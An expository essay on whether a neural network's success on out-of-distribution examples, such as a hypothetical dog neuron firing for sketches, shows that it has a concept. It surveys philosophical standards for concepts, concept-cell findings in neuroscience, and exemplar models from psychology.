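# Generalisation beyond the training data as evidence of concepts in neural networks

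## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A network that names the subject of a photograph starts with arbitrary numerical settings, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's answers mostly match labels that people supplied. If the training went well, the network also gives correct answers for photographs outside its training data. Researchers call this generalisation, and it sometimes extends to kinds of example that the training data did not contain, such as drawings. Some researchers take this success as a sign that the network has learned a concept, such as *dog* or *addition*. Others reply that a large enough stock of surface patterns can produce the same success. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the network, because a concept and a stock of patterns can produce the same answers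 on every example tried so far but different answers on the next one.

### A neuron that fires for sketches

In a hypothetical case, a network learns to name the subjects of images by training only on photographs. A researcher finds one neuron that fires for photographs of dogs but not for those of cats, cars or chairs. The neuron also fires when the researcher shows the network pencil sketches of dogs.

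On the concept reading, the neuron represents what dogs have in common, and it fires for the sketches because they preserve those shared characteristics. On the pattern-collection reading, the neuron sums the outputs of separate detectors, such as those for a drooping ear, a muzzle in profile and a certain curve of the back. These detectors are related only in that each helped with photographs of dogs. The neuron fires for the sketches because pencil lines happen to trigger a few of them.

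Both readings fit everything the researcher has seen. They give different predictions for other images, such as a sketch of a dog curled up asleep that shows none of the listed parts, or a drawing of a teapot whose spout has the right curve.

### The working vocabulary

A neuron, or unit, is one element of a network. It takes in numbers from other elements, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and outputs a number, its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or 0.666. A final rule changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. "The dog neuron fires" means that its activation is high. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. Pixels enter the first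 layer, and the last layer outputs scores for the possible labels.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as fur or a pointed ear. The network may encode fur in a single neuron or as a direction across many neurons, meaning a particular combination in which some activations rise and others fall.

Training reduces a network's error through a method called gradient descent (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). When the network classifies a spaniel as a cat, the method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Any weights that lower the error on the photographs will do, so the method doesn't require the network to form a concept.

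The training distribution describes which kinds of example appear in the training data and how often. Here the examples are photographs, perhaps with many Labradors and few Afghan hounds. A held-out test uses photographs that come from the same distribution but were kept out of training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples of a different kind, such as the sketches.

Papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in different ways. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) arranges generalisation on a scale from new samples through new distributions to new domains and beyond. On this scale, recognising cartoons after learning from photographs is a change of domain, one step past a change of distribution. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reserves "out-of-distribution" for categories without their own label in training, such as rangoli, a South Asian decorative art.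 The dog sketches would not qualify, because they change the style but keep the category. Readers therefore need to check what changed between training and testing when a paper claims OOD success.

A held-out test cannot replace an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) show why in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using a classifier of cats and dogs. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. One rule outputs the correct animal. Another outputs the correct animal when the pixel is red and the opposite animal when it is yellow. Both rules fit all the training photographs and will pass any held-out test from the same source, but they disagree on every image whose top-left pixel is yellow. The classic guarantees of learning theory don't help choose between the two rules, because they apply only when training and test examples come from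 the same distribution.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned rule remains accurate on new kinds of example. Suppose there are n features, the true rule depends on at most k of them, and the learner considers only rules that also depend on at most k. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors, about (d + k log n)/ε training examples are enough, where d measures the flexibility of the rules and ε is the tolerable error rate. With high probability, every such rule that fits the training examples will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the new ones, provided that the old and new examples have the same distribution on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use. The examples may differ in any other way.

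The theorem makes it less surprising if the dog neuron succeeds on sketches. If the right answer and the neuron both depend on outline, and outlines in sketches resemble those in photographs, we should expect the neuron to succeed however much the colour and texture differ. Success would show that the neuron relies on something sketches and photographs share. Whether that counts as a concept depends on which theory of concepts one adopts.

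### Sufficient, necessary, or only evidence

"It generalises, so it has the concept" can express claims of very different strength.

The sufficiency claim is that generalisation to new kinds of example guarantees that a network has the concept. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues for a strong version of this claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. Part of its argument is that many networks consist of linear pieces, so they continue in a straight line far from the training data and cannot follow a target that curves. This is a good reason to doubt that a fitted approximation will hold up indefinitely far from the data, but a weaker reason to think that success on a few hundred sketches proves the network has the right structure. Sketches may be close to photographs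 in the respects the network uses.

An experiment in the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's *What do neurons really want?* (2019) is also evidence against sufficiency. Kreiman trained a small network to sort images into six categories: biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It reached 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 16.7%. Kreiman then showed it human faces and houses, without further training, and gave the activations of its six output units to a simple linear classifier, which told faces from houses 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sports car unit helped most, because it responded more to faces than to houses. An experimenter who had shown the network only faces and houses might have called this unit a face neuron, although its average activation was about ten times as high for sports cars as for faces.

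The added classifier learned from labelled faces and houses, so the network did not name these new categories unaided. But the six units already carried the information that separated the two, and no one would credit the network with the concept of a house. Kreiman grants that such units achieve some abstraction when they label new images from their own categories, but he calls this "concrete visual shape semantics" to distinguish it from meaning that goes beyond visual features.

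According to the necessity claim, a network that fails on the new examples lacks the concept. Freiesleben's example of a child who can add positive numbers but stumbles on negative ones makes this doubtful, because the child has learned addition to a degree. Networks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the concept. The early layers of the dog network might lose faint pencil lines, so the neuron never receives anything dog-like. In a controlled study, *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) found that correct features are necessary but not sufficient for OOD generalisation. If having the concept means having the correct features, a network can have it and still fail the test. The finding that correct features are necessary supports the sufficiency claim, because it implies that a network that passes must have had them. It is unclear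 how far this applies to dogs, since nobody can write down the correct features of a dog as one can for a mathematical function.

The evidential claim is more modest: success on new kinds of example makes the concept reading more probable. *Tropical Attention* (2025), which concerns networks that learn algorithms, calls success on new values "the clearest evidence" that a model has learned a rule and not a lookup table. How much the evidence is worth depends on a comparison, which Bayes' rule makes exact:

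odds after the test = odds before the test × P(success if concept) / P(success if pattern collection)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron with the concept would fire for the sketches with probability 0.9. If a pattern collection would fire for them with probability 0.6, seeing the neuron fire raises the odds that it has the concept from even to only 3 to 2. If that probability is 0.05, the odds rise to 18 to 1. The firing is therefore stronger evidence for the concept when a pattern collection is less likely to produce it. A pattern collection is more likely to fire if the sketches share many local shapes with photographs, or if they slipped into the training data unnoticed.

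### A concept in the network or in one neuron

Even a convincing success does not show where in the network the concept is. Freiesleben treats "networks learn human concepts" and "single units represent them" as separate hypotheses, and sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must change what the network can do with that concept. The sketch experiment bears only on the first condition, because the dog neuron could fire for every drawing of a dog without influencing the label the network gives.

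The network could label sketches correctly even while this neuron was inactive, because the relevant information could lie along a direction across hundreds of other neurons. Results on image classifiers suggest that information is spread out in this way. In one network that Freiesleben discusses, researchers matched up to 37 units to the concept *aeroplane*, though a match required only a 4% overlap between the region where a unit was active and the region that people had marked. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts along with some that humans do not use, and that the evidence for storage in single units is weak. This judgement is based mainly on networks trained on labelled data.

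One can also look for a concept in the activations as a whole. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* compares the activation patterns that different images of one category produce. The patterns were fairly stable for cats, dogs and cars, which had labels in training, but varied much more for rangoli images, which the networks assigned to many unrelated labels. The networks may well have extracted useful features from the rangoli images, but they did not organise the images as a person who knows rangoli would.

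### Why single neurons drew attention

The search for concepts in single neurons comes from brain research. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The electrodes picked up 993 units, about a third of them single neurons and the rest small groups of neurons that the recordings could not separate. Of all the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not fire for other women dressed as Catwoman. Eight units responded to both a person or object and the matching name. The study later inspired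 a search for similar units in artificial networks, which found a "Spider-Man neuron".

Many people connected the result with the "grandmother cell". The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin introduced the name in a 1969 lecture, in a mocking tale about a surgeon. The surgeon removes the brain cells that represent a patient's mother, which erases her from the patient's memory, and then looks for the cells for grandmothers. Blakeslee (2005) told New York Times readers in *A Neuron With Halle Berry's Name on It* that such cells may exist after all.

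Quian Quiroga rejected the label "grandmother cell" because it implies one cell for each concept and one concept for each cell. "I'm very against this view," he says in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025). The original paper already contained the reasons. Some units responded to more than one person. The sessions were also short and covered a tiny part of what a patient might recognise, and if half an hour of pictures is enough to find one that drives a given cell, that cell probably responds to other things as well. A follow-up paper was titled *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), where "sparse" means that only a small fraction of cells responds to any one thing.

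The parallel with the dog neuron is limited because the patients had seen Halle Berry's face and read her name long before the experiment. Quian Quiroga and colleagues themselves suggest that the responses probably came from encountering these different stimuli in association with one person. In the dog case, this would be like having the sketches in the training data. The recordings show that one neuron can respond across photographs, drawings and text, but not that its response extends to a kind of example that was new to the patient.

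Researchers still disagree about what the cells respond to. Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 study, finds the responses to written names particularly striking but notes that nobody measured how visually alike the pictures were. Another group proposed, based on more recent recordings, that some of these cells respond to visual similarity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that the group showed each picture only once and counted a response at two standard deviations above the resting level, whereas the 2005 study required five. They describe a cell that fired for photographs and the written name of the actor Mr. T. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. They interpret this as an association from the patient's own experience, since a cell for the films' characters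 should have fired for Stallone too.

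## Choosing what counts as having a concept

Two researchers can agree on everything the dog neuron does and still disagree about whether it represents the concept *dog*. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, which people need for sorting things, drawing inferences, remembering, learning and deciding. Philosophers agree on this much but dispute what kind of thing a concept is.

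A demanding definition of a concept can rule out neural networks before anyone tests them. If concepts require consciousness, for example, how a neuron responds to sketches hardly matters. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, adopts a modest definition to avoid excluding networks by definition alone. A network could in principle meet any of the six standards below, but they differ in how much a test on new kinds of example can establish.

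### Sorting, and the part that does it

The least demanding standard treats having a concept as an ability, so a system has the concept *dog* if it can tell dogs from everything else. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from an account of this kind, which requires neither mental states nor consciousness. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. A network has the extension if its activations separate members from non-members. Having the meaning involves representing some relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Räz counts both extension and meaning as relevant to whether a network has a concept.

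By the sorting standard, success on new kinds of example is direct proof that a network has the concept for those kinds. A network that recognises dogs in sketches as well as photographs covers more of the concept's extension than one that recognises them only in photographs. The method doesn't matter, so a collection of patterns that sorted every image correctly would have the concept, and so would a network that did it by comparing each image with stored examples. Anyone who considers these lesser achievements already holds a stricter standard.

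Sorting also leaves it unclear which concept a system has, because a limited set of examples fits many concepts. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, so a detector built from the set may respond to orange. Räz points out that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. New kinds of example help because they separate features that occurred together in the original set. A pencil sketch of a basketball contains no orange, so a detector that responds to it is not simply an orange detector, though it may still be a circle detector.

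Freiesleben gives concepts a second role besides sorting. Someone who has the concept *metro* can tell that it applies to the systems in both Munich and London, but concepts also enable people to do things, as *addition* enables a child to solve unfamiliar sums. Freiesleben sets two corresponding conditions for part of a network, whether a single neuron or something larger, to represent a concept. Instances of the concept must activate that part, and the part must affect what the network can do. Freiesleben uses "represents" in its scientific sense, which doesn't require a mind. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the variable m represents mass because a larger m leads to a stronger predicted pull.

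To test the dog neuron's role, a researcher can switch it off and show the network the same sketches and photographs again. If the network stops labelling dogs correctly but still recognises cats and cars, the neuron meets both conditions. In practice, switching off such neurons often has little effect. Even a neuron that meets both conditions may be a pattern collection, because a sum of ear, muzzle and back detectors could produce the label "dog" just as well.

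### One state for many appearances

Same-tracking, which means recognising a thing as the same when it turns up again looking different, may be a better ability to start from than classifying. Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, argues that thinking about a thing, such as clouds, requires a "unicept", a mental item that collects information about that one thing. Collecting this information depends on same-tracking. A review of Millikan's 2017 book *Beyond Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists ways this can go wrong. A person can have two unicepts for one thing, as the ancients had for Venus, or one that mixes up two things, or one for something that doesn't exist, such as a child's unicept of Santa Claus. Millikan presents unicepts as an alternative to concepts, but Shea's *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* treats the theory as one of concepts because it covers the same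 phenomena as its rivals.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply same-tracking to language models, which are networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. They distinguish three tiers of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that connects the many descriptions and appearances of one thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
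- Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a compact circuit that produces them.

Success on new examples is evidence of different kinds of understanding in different cases. The dog neuron is a possible example of conceptual understanding, while a network that correctly adds numbers absent from its training data is a possible example of principled understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature activates for indirect descriptions of the bridge, mentions of it in several languages, and pictures of it. This shows sensitivity to the bridge, but a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also be sensitive to it. Researchers therefore also checked specificity, and found that the feature activated most strongly only when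 the bridge was present.

Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to play a causal part in what the model does. This responds to the sceptical objection that any program that predicts well must contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so a correlation doesn't make the feature a representation of the bridge. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that one internal state unifies many appearances of a thing, but poor evidence about generalisation, because the training data probably contained the bridge in most of these forms.

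If the dog neuron also responds to a sketch of a dog, a single state connects one more appearance of dogs with the others, which adds to the evidence for sensitivity. Testing specificity requires sketches of wolves, foxes and sheep, and testing causal role requires an intervention. Millikan's own version is even harder to meet, because a network that only labels photographs has nowhere to collect information about dogs.

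Many philosophers also hold that a concept must allow for mistakes, so that someone who has *dog* can apply it wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz discuss two ways for a network to qualify. On one view, it is enough that people can assess its answers. On another, the internal state must have the function of representing dogs, and training can supply that function because it selects states for their effects. If so, firing for a teapot would be an error and need not mean that the neuron represents "dog or teapot". But the dog network was trained only on photographs, so it is debatable whether the state's function is to represent dogs or only dogs in photographs.

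### Abstraction in stages

*Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner, 2018) examines how convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, come to treat different appearances alike. Such a network slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling unit then passes on only the largest output from several neighbouring filters, so the next layer receives the edge's approximate position but not its exact position or angle. That layer combines edges into angles and shapes, and further rounds of pooling and combining build up to whole objects.

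Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction" and also describes it geometrically. Each image is a point in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. At first, a chair seen from the front lies far from the same chair seen from behind, and the regions for different categories are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Successive layers unfold the sheets until a simple boundary can separate the categories.

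The philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this as a mental picture with contradictory properties. Buckner suggests that the idea could instead be a region of the space that contains every kind of triangle without being a picture of any of them.

On this account, abstraction comes in degrees. One way of representing images is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the variation that makes those tasks harder. These "nuisance variables" typically include size, position and rotation.

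Style is another, so the account is especially relevant to sketches. Buckner cites a project in which researchers used a network trained only to recognise objects to separate a picture's content from its style. They redrew a photograph of a row of buildings in the styles of Van Gogh and Munch, and suspected that the network had to adjust for style in order to recognise objects. By this definition, a dog neuron that responds equally well to photographs and sketches is more abstract, relative to recognising dogs across styles, than one that responds only to photographs. Generalisation is then part of abstraction as well as evidence for it. Finding out whether the network built up this tolerance in stages would also require examining its earlier layers.

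Transformational abstraction also makes it harder to distinguish a concept from a collection of patterns. A pooling unit is a small collection of detectors and becomes active if any one of them does. But its detectors respond to shifted or turned versions of one pattern, whereas an ear detector and a muzzle detector respond to different patterns. Some of the network's tolerance for shifts and turns comes from its design. The network applies the same filter across the whole image, so it can detect an edge in a corner where no training photograph had one. Success on familiar objects in new positions may therefore reflect how engineers built the network more than what it learned.

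Buckner's claim about these networks concerns "subjective category representations", not concepts in the fullest sense, which would require agreement between thinkers and objective standards of correctness. It treats abstraction as one component of intelligence among others. Buckner's later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, is more ambitious. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), the book argues that suitably configured networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties.

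### Links to other concepts

A person who has the concept *dog* can recognise dogs and also expects a dog to eat, to have had parents and perhaps to sit when told. Boge builds this requirement into a standard that draws on animal research. The parrot Alex answered questions about whether objects were the same or different in colour, shape or number, even when the objects were new to him. The philosophers Newen and Bartels inferred from such cases that nobody can have just one concept. On their account, an animal that has the concept of one colour must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two properties of another sort, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours.

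Boge argues that networks usually have something less than a concept, a "functional concept proxy". Something in a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T, but fails to do so in at least one task outside T. To expose a proxy, researchers can alter the task slightly and look for missing links to other concepts, or for links to things that mean nothing.

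Success on sketches therefore adds one more task to T, and no finite list of successes can show that every task outside T would go equally well. Boge illustrates this with an imagined version of Alex, who has seen only perfect circles but correctly calls a yellow ellipse round. When the experimenter slightly changes the ellipse's proportions and darkens the yellow, Alex fails. Boge concludes that this Alex could only group some stimuli together and did not have the concept *round*, despite succeeding on a new kind of example.

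Two networks from physics show how much a network can do with a proxy. One learned to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. When researchers removed the information about the particle's mass from the data in one version of the simulation, the network did no better than guessing. Another, SciNet, learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. Of its three internal units for summarising the past motion, one came to match the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another came to match the spring constant, and the third stayed almost inactive. Within their tasks, these networks use mass or damping much as a physicist would. Boge still denies that the collision network has the concept *mass*, because nothing in it represents particles that scatter or decay.

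Another of Boge's examples is less convincing. An image generator that produced bedrooms sometimes added greyish-violet smudges, and Boge argues that a network that treats smudges as belonging with beds has learned only correlations between pixels. But the smudges might come from the way the network draws, like the checkerboard patterns Buckner describes, which networks produce when they expand a compressed representation into a full image. A drawing flaw of this kind would not show that the network lacks the concept *bed*.

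There is also evidence that networks learn some of the right links. Räz discusses a network that learned to label scenes such as airfields and hangars and developed a unit for aeroplanes, although no label named them. Räz takes such findings as evidence that networks learn something about meaning as well as extension. However, while an aeroplane makes the network more likely to answer "hangar", the network has no way to represent that hangars are for storing aeroplanes. Boge expected the case for real concepts to improve once systems handled several kinds of input. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a step in that direction because it connects pictures of the bridge with text about it, which a network limited to photographs and labels cannot do.

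### Recombination

Someone who can think that Rex is asleep and that Felix is hungry can presumably also think that Rex is hungry. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this ability a condition on thought, which he called the generality constraint. *The Generality of Particular Thought* formulates it as the requirement that a person who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, for some reasonable range of alternatives. That paper defends only a weak version, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that concepts must be freely recombinable.

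The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point, known as systematicity, in a 1988 critique of neural networks. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "rabbits" stands for the same thing both times, not just for something similar.

In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned ideas from Fodor's work into tests that a network can pass or fail. They generated images in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline, so that a "dax" consisted of smooth ovals in a horizontal arrangement. They tested five networks, of which three had already learned from large image collections and two started from scratch. There were four tests:

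- Grounding: does the network's label depend on the properties that define the class? The researchers compared images that differed in a single property, and the networks were right about 98% of the time.
- Reuse: is "vertical" the same internal state whatever shape it occurs with? The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the layout, shape or outline from the activations for some classes, then applied it to other classes. When it had learned from only one class per property, it was right about 75% of the time. It did better after learning from more classes.
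- Modularity: can researchers erase the layout from the activations and still read off the shape and the outline? They largely could.
- Causation: does a network that has lost the layout stop telling apart classes that differ only in layout? None of the five did.

The networks largely passed the tests of grounding, reuse and modularity, but all failed the test of causation. Lovering and Pavlick leave two explanations open. The networks' labels may have depended on a part of the activations that the researchers did not erase, or the erasing method may have been at fault, since it removed only information that a linear classifier could use.

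The same experiments show why failure on new kinds of example doesn't prove that a network lacks recombinable concepts. In one version, 99% of the training images of each class had the same colour. When colour no longer indicated the class, the pretrained networks' accuracy fell to 75%, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing. Lovering and Pavlick point out that an explicitly symbolic program could have a similar drop, because the training data make the correct class look improbable. They also showed the original images to 150 people, whose majority answer matched the correct label only 63% of the time. Many could not see the difference between a smooth and a fuzzy outline, but this limit of eyesight doesn't suggest that they lacked the concepts.

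Success with sketches is not much help either, because a sketch changes the style of a dog but not how it is combined with other things. A more relevant test would check whether the same internal state stands for *dog* in "dog under a table" and "table on a dog". The tests by Lovering and Pavlick do not check this, because their classes are lists of properties in which order makes no difference.

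### Concepts that people do not have

A network's concepts may differ from people's. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so *smartphone* became a human concept only recently. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes might use their shape, or other cues that people notice, such as shoelaces. It might also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in the training data. The texture will help the network recognise sweaters elsewhere, while the background will not. Freiesleben cites research by Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded that networks do rely on features like this texture, and speculates that there are more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

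Boge is reluctant to call these "alien concepts" because a change to an image too slight for people to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who had put on a little make-up, we would not explain the failure by saying the officer had an alien concept. This is a fair objection to features that break down so easily, but not to stable features that are merely unfamiliar. Boge accepts that networks may succeed through features of the data for which scientists have no concept yet. This is the "Actually Smart Hans Problem" of the paper's title, named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

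"This neuron has a concept" and "this neuron has the concept *dog*" are therefore different claims. Sketches test the second, because people draw them and decide which ones show dogs. A neuron that responds to a texture found in the coats of all dogs and no other animals would generalise to new breeds and poses but fail on every pencil outline. The failure would show that its category differs from ours, not that it has none. If a neuron succeeds on the sketches, its category matches ours there but may differ elsewhere.

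### The standards applied to the dog neuron

The table assumes that the neuron fires for sketches of dogs and not for sketches of other things.

| Standard | What it requires | What the sketches show | Does generalisation alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The neuron separates dogs from everything else | It does so for one more kind of image | Yes, for the kinds of image tested |
| Functional role | The neuron is active for dogs, and the network handles dogs differently without it | The neuron is active for dogs | No; someone has to remove or alter the neuron |
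| Unification | One state, specific to dogs and used by the network, connects their many appearances | The state connects one more appearance | No; it also takes near misses, such as wolves, and an intervention |
| Successive transformation | Tolerance of irrelevant variation builds up through the layers | The neuron tolerates a change of style | Yes for the tolerance, no for how it arose |
| Inferential role | The state has the right links to other concepts, such as *animal* | A possible proxy works in one more task | No; a proxy could pass too |
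| Recombination | The same state combines freely with others | Very little, unless the sketches show dogs in new combinations | No; failure would not settle it either |

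## Ruling out similarity to stored examples

A system that only stores examples can also respond correctly to things it has never encountered. It compares the new item with its stored examples and chooses the category whose members are most similar overall. If the dog network worked this way, it would classify a sketch of a spaniel as a dog just because the sketch resembled the training photographs of dogs more than those of cats, cars or chairs, and nothing in the network would represent what dogs have in common. This is a serious objection to the claim that generalisation is sufficient, unless a concept requires only the ability to sort. Psychologists faced the same objection in the 1970s, when they found that stored examples could explain some of their best evidence that people form abstractions.

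### A pattern nobody had seen

In one kind of categorisation experiment, an experimenter scatters dots at random to make a pattern, the prototype, then shifts the dots to make several distorted versions. People learn to sort the distortions of a few prototypes into categories without seeing the prototypes themselves. Posner and Keele reported such an experiment in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). According to its abstract, people found the unseen prototype easier to classify than other new patterns from the same category. Posner and Keele inferred that people abstract information about the prototype from the examples, but could not tell whether this happened during learning or only when the prototype appeared in the test.

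*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) describes two later results that seemed to strengthen the case. People classified unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on. After several days, they had forgotten more about the training patterns than about the prototypes. Both results make sense if people form a summary of each category that outlasts their memories of individual patterns. Theories of this kind are called prototype models. In an exemplar model, people instead keep only the individual examples and compare new items with those.

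Medin and Schaffer proposed an exemplar model that gives two items a similarity between 0 and 1 on each dimension, such as colour or shape, then multiplies these values to get an overall similarity. One large difference can therefore outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in most respects, but it isn't alive, and a value near zero on that dimension brings the product close to zero. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, this model fitted people's answers better than models that add the evidence from separate dimensions, including prototype models.

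Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, used a computer simulation to show how a store of examples could even produce a prototype that had never been stored. Each memory was a list of 23 values, ten for the category's name and 13 for the pattern. Hintzman generated prototypes at random, reversed four of the 13 pattern values to make each example, and stored only the examples. He then prompted the simulation with a category's name. Its answer was the sum of all the memories, each weighted by the cube of its similarity to the prompt, so a memory with similarity 0.8 had a weight of 0.512 and one with similarity 0.2 had a weight of only 0.008.

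In one typical run with nine examples, the simulation's answer had the wrong sign on only one of the 13 pattern values, although every stored example differed from the prototype on four. The answer was closer to the prototype than any stored example because the examples had different errors, which largely cancelled out.

The simulation also reproduced the difference in forgetting between old examples and prototypes. When Hintzman erased about three quarters of the stored values at random, classification of old examples suffered more than classification of prototypes. An old example depends heavily on its own memory, while a prototype is moderately similar to many memories, so losing parts of each does less harm. Hintzman doesn't deny that people can form abstractions and remember them, for instance when they try to define a word. But the simulation shows that classifying an unseen prototype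 well is weak evidence that they have done so.

### The formula, worked through

The usual exemplar formula comes from later work by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. It gives the probability that someone assigns an item x to category A:

P(A) = sum of exp(−c × distance from x) over the stored A examples / the same sum over all stored examples

The constant c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets c to 1. For items with clearly separate dimensions, the distance is the "city-block" distance, which is the sum of the differences on each dimension. With this distance, the formula is equivalent to Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

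Suppose each item has two measurements. The system has stored four A examples, at (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3), and four B examples, at (5,5), (5,7), (7,5) and (7,7). A new item appears at (2,2), the centre of category A. It is at distance 2 from each A example, so each contributes exp(−2), or 0.135, for a total of 0.541. The B examples, at distances 6, 8, 8 and 10, contribute a total of only 0.003. The probability of answering A is 0.541 / (0.541 + 0.003), or about 0.99.

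| Item | Stored? | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2), the centre of A | No | 0.541 | 0.003 | 0.994 |
| (4,2), outside the edge of A | No | 0.307 | 0.024 | 0.929 |
| (3,3), an A example | Yes | 1.289 | 0.024 | 0.982 |

The system stores no average, boundary or rule, yet it classifies both new items well. It is slightly more confident about the unseen centre than about the stored example at (3,3), which lies closer to category B. A network that performs as well on new examples as on its training examples could therefore still be relying on similarity to stored examples.

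Testing on items farther from the training examples doesn't necessarily reveal such a system. An item at (20,20) is so far from the eight stored examples that its similarities to them add up to less than one hundred-billionth. The formula still assigns it to B with a probability of 0.9997, because the result depends only on how similar the item is to one category relative to the other. A sketch could likewise be very unlike every photograph in the training data and still be labelled "dog" with high confidence.

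Nosofsky uses the total similarity differently, to predict whether people will recognise an item as one they have seen before. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs. They were most confident when classifying prototypes they had never seen, but were most likely to recognise descriptions that had appeared often. Other psychologists had interpreted this as evidence that people store abstract information as well as examples. Nosofsky's exemplar model reproduced both patterns with a single adjustable number. The rank correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

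### Pigeons and new photographs

Researchers cannot ask an animal or a network what rule it follows. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at pictures that contained people but not at other pictures. The pigeons learned to tell the pictures apart and responded correctly to new ones.

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable extended the result to trees, water and one particular woman. The tree experiment used 1,840 photographs from all four seasons, with trees near and far and often partly hidden. Pictures without trees included a stick of celery and a vine on a cement wall. After about 75 sessions, the researchers tested the pigeons on ten sets of 80 new pictures. They measured how often a pigeon pecked faster at a picture from the rewarded category than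 at one from outside it, where guessing would give 50%. The average was about 85% for trees and 79% for both water and the woman. The pigeons did about as well with new pictures as in ordinary training sessions.

This was a held-out test, because the new photographs came from the same photographer and range of scenes as the training photographs. The pigeons had also seen hundreds of pictures by then, so a new picture of a tree probably resembled several old ones.

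Experiments that varied the number of training pictures support this explanation. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes pigeons that learned to peck one of four keys for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. After training with one picture per category, they classified 27% of new pictures correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 45% with four training pictures per category and 62% with 12. Zentall and colleagues suggest that a larger training set made each new picture more likely to resemble one that the pigeons remembered. A prototype model could also explain the improvement, since more examples give a better estimate of each category's average.

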